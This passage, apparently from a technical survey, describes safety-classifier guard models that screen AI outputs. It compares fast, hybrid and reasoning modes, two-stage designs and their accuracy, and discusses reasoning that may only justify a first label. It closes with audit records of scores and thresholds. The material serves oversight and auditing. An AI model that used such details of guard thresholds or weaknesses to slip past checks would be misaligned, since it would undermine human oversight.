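The gain under changed policies was also small compared with the errors that remained. When a new rule banned something the usual policy allowed, accuracy was 54.2% in fast mode, 56.3% in hybrid mode and 57.0% in slow mode. More reasoning would not have fixed most of these mistakes.

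Using one model for both stages also creates a risk that its reasoning will simply justify its first label. To reduce this risk, SingGuard's developers rewarded the final answer during reinforcement learning but left the first token out of the update. A separate reasoning guard that is not given the fast guard's verdict avoids the problem but requires running two models.

CT0's results on cybersecurity tasks show how much the benefit depends on the task. On most tasks, the two-stage version wrote out answers for 9% to 36% of cases and lost at most 2 points. It did better than writing every answer when identifying phishing. When judging findings from security tests, it lost 8 points even though it wrote out answers for half of them. When selecting evidence for malware reports, it was slower than writing every answer because it ran a slow selection step and then wrote an answer for every case.

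CT0 also saved time by rewriting only the uncertain fields in 52% of records, which took about a fifth as long as writing every field. A guard model could similarly reason about one uncertain category and keep its other answers.

*SafeLens* (2026) applies the two-stage design to video, where reasoning about every clip would take an especially large amount of compute. A small probe screens each clip, and a reasoning model then examines the difficult ones.

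### Records for later audit

An auditor needs to know which rules and settings produced a decision, but a saved explanation doesn't include all of this information. The invented records below show what a developer could save for the forged doctor's note under each design.

| Record | Verdict first | Reasoning switched on | Two guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy version | 14 | 14 | 14 for both |
| Verdict score | 0.62 | 0.99, after the trace | 0.62 from the fast guard, 0.99 from the reasoning guard |
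| Threshold | 0.5 | 0.5 | Pass on from 0.3 to 0.7, then 0.5 |
| Category code | S2 | S2 | S2 from each |
| Reasoning | After the verdict, two days later | Before the verdict | Before the reasoning guard's verdict |

The record should also include the model's version and the exact text of any reasoning, because running the model again might produce different reasoning, especially with random sampling switched on.

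Reasoning can influence a verdict only if the classifier writes it before the verdict, and Na's resampling tests suggest that even then its details often have little effect.

Developers who use a switchable model should record the mode and any length limit for every decision, because the same score can mean different things in different modes.

When a system uses two guards, the record should keep the fast guard's verdict even if the reasoning guard changes it. An evaluator can then count the changed verdicts and have people check whether the changes were right. If SingGuard's hybrid mode stops early, the record will have no category code, so a developer who needs codes for every flagged item should use fast mode for those items.

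Saved scores let a developer test a new threshold without running the guard again. If the threshold for immediate verdicts rose from 0.5 to 0.65, the developer could see from the record that the doctor's note, which scored 0.62, would no longer be flagged. But a new policy can change the score itself, so to find out what version 15 would have done, the developer has to run the guard on the original conversation again.
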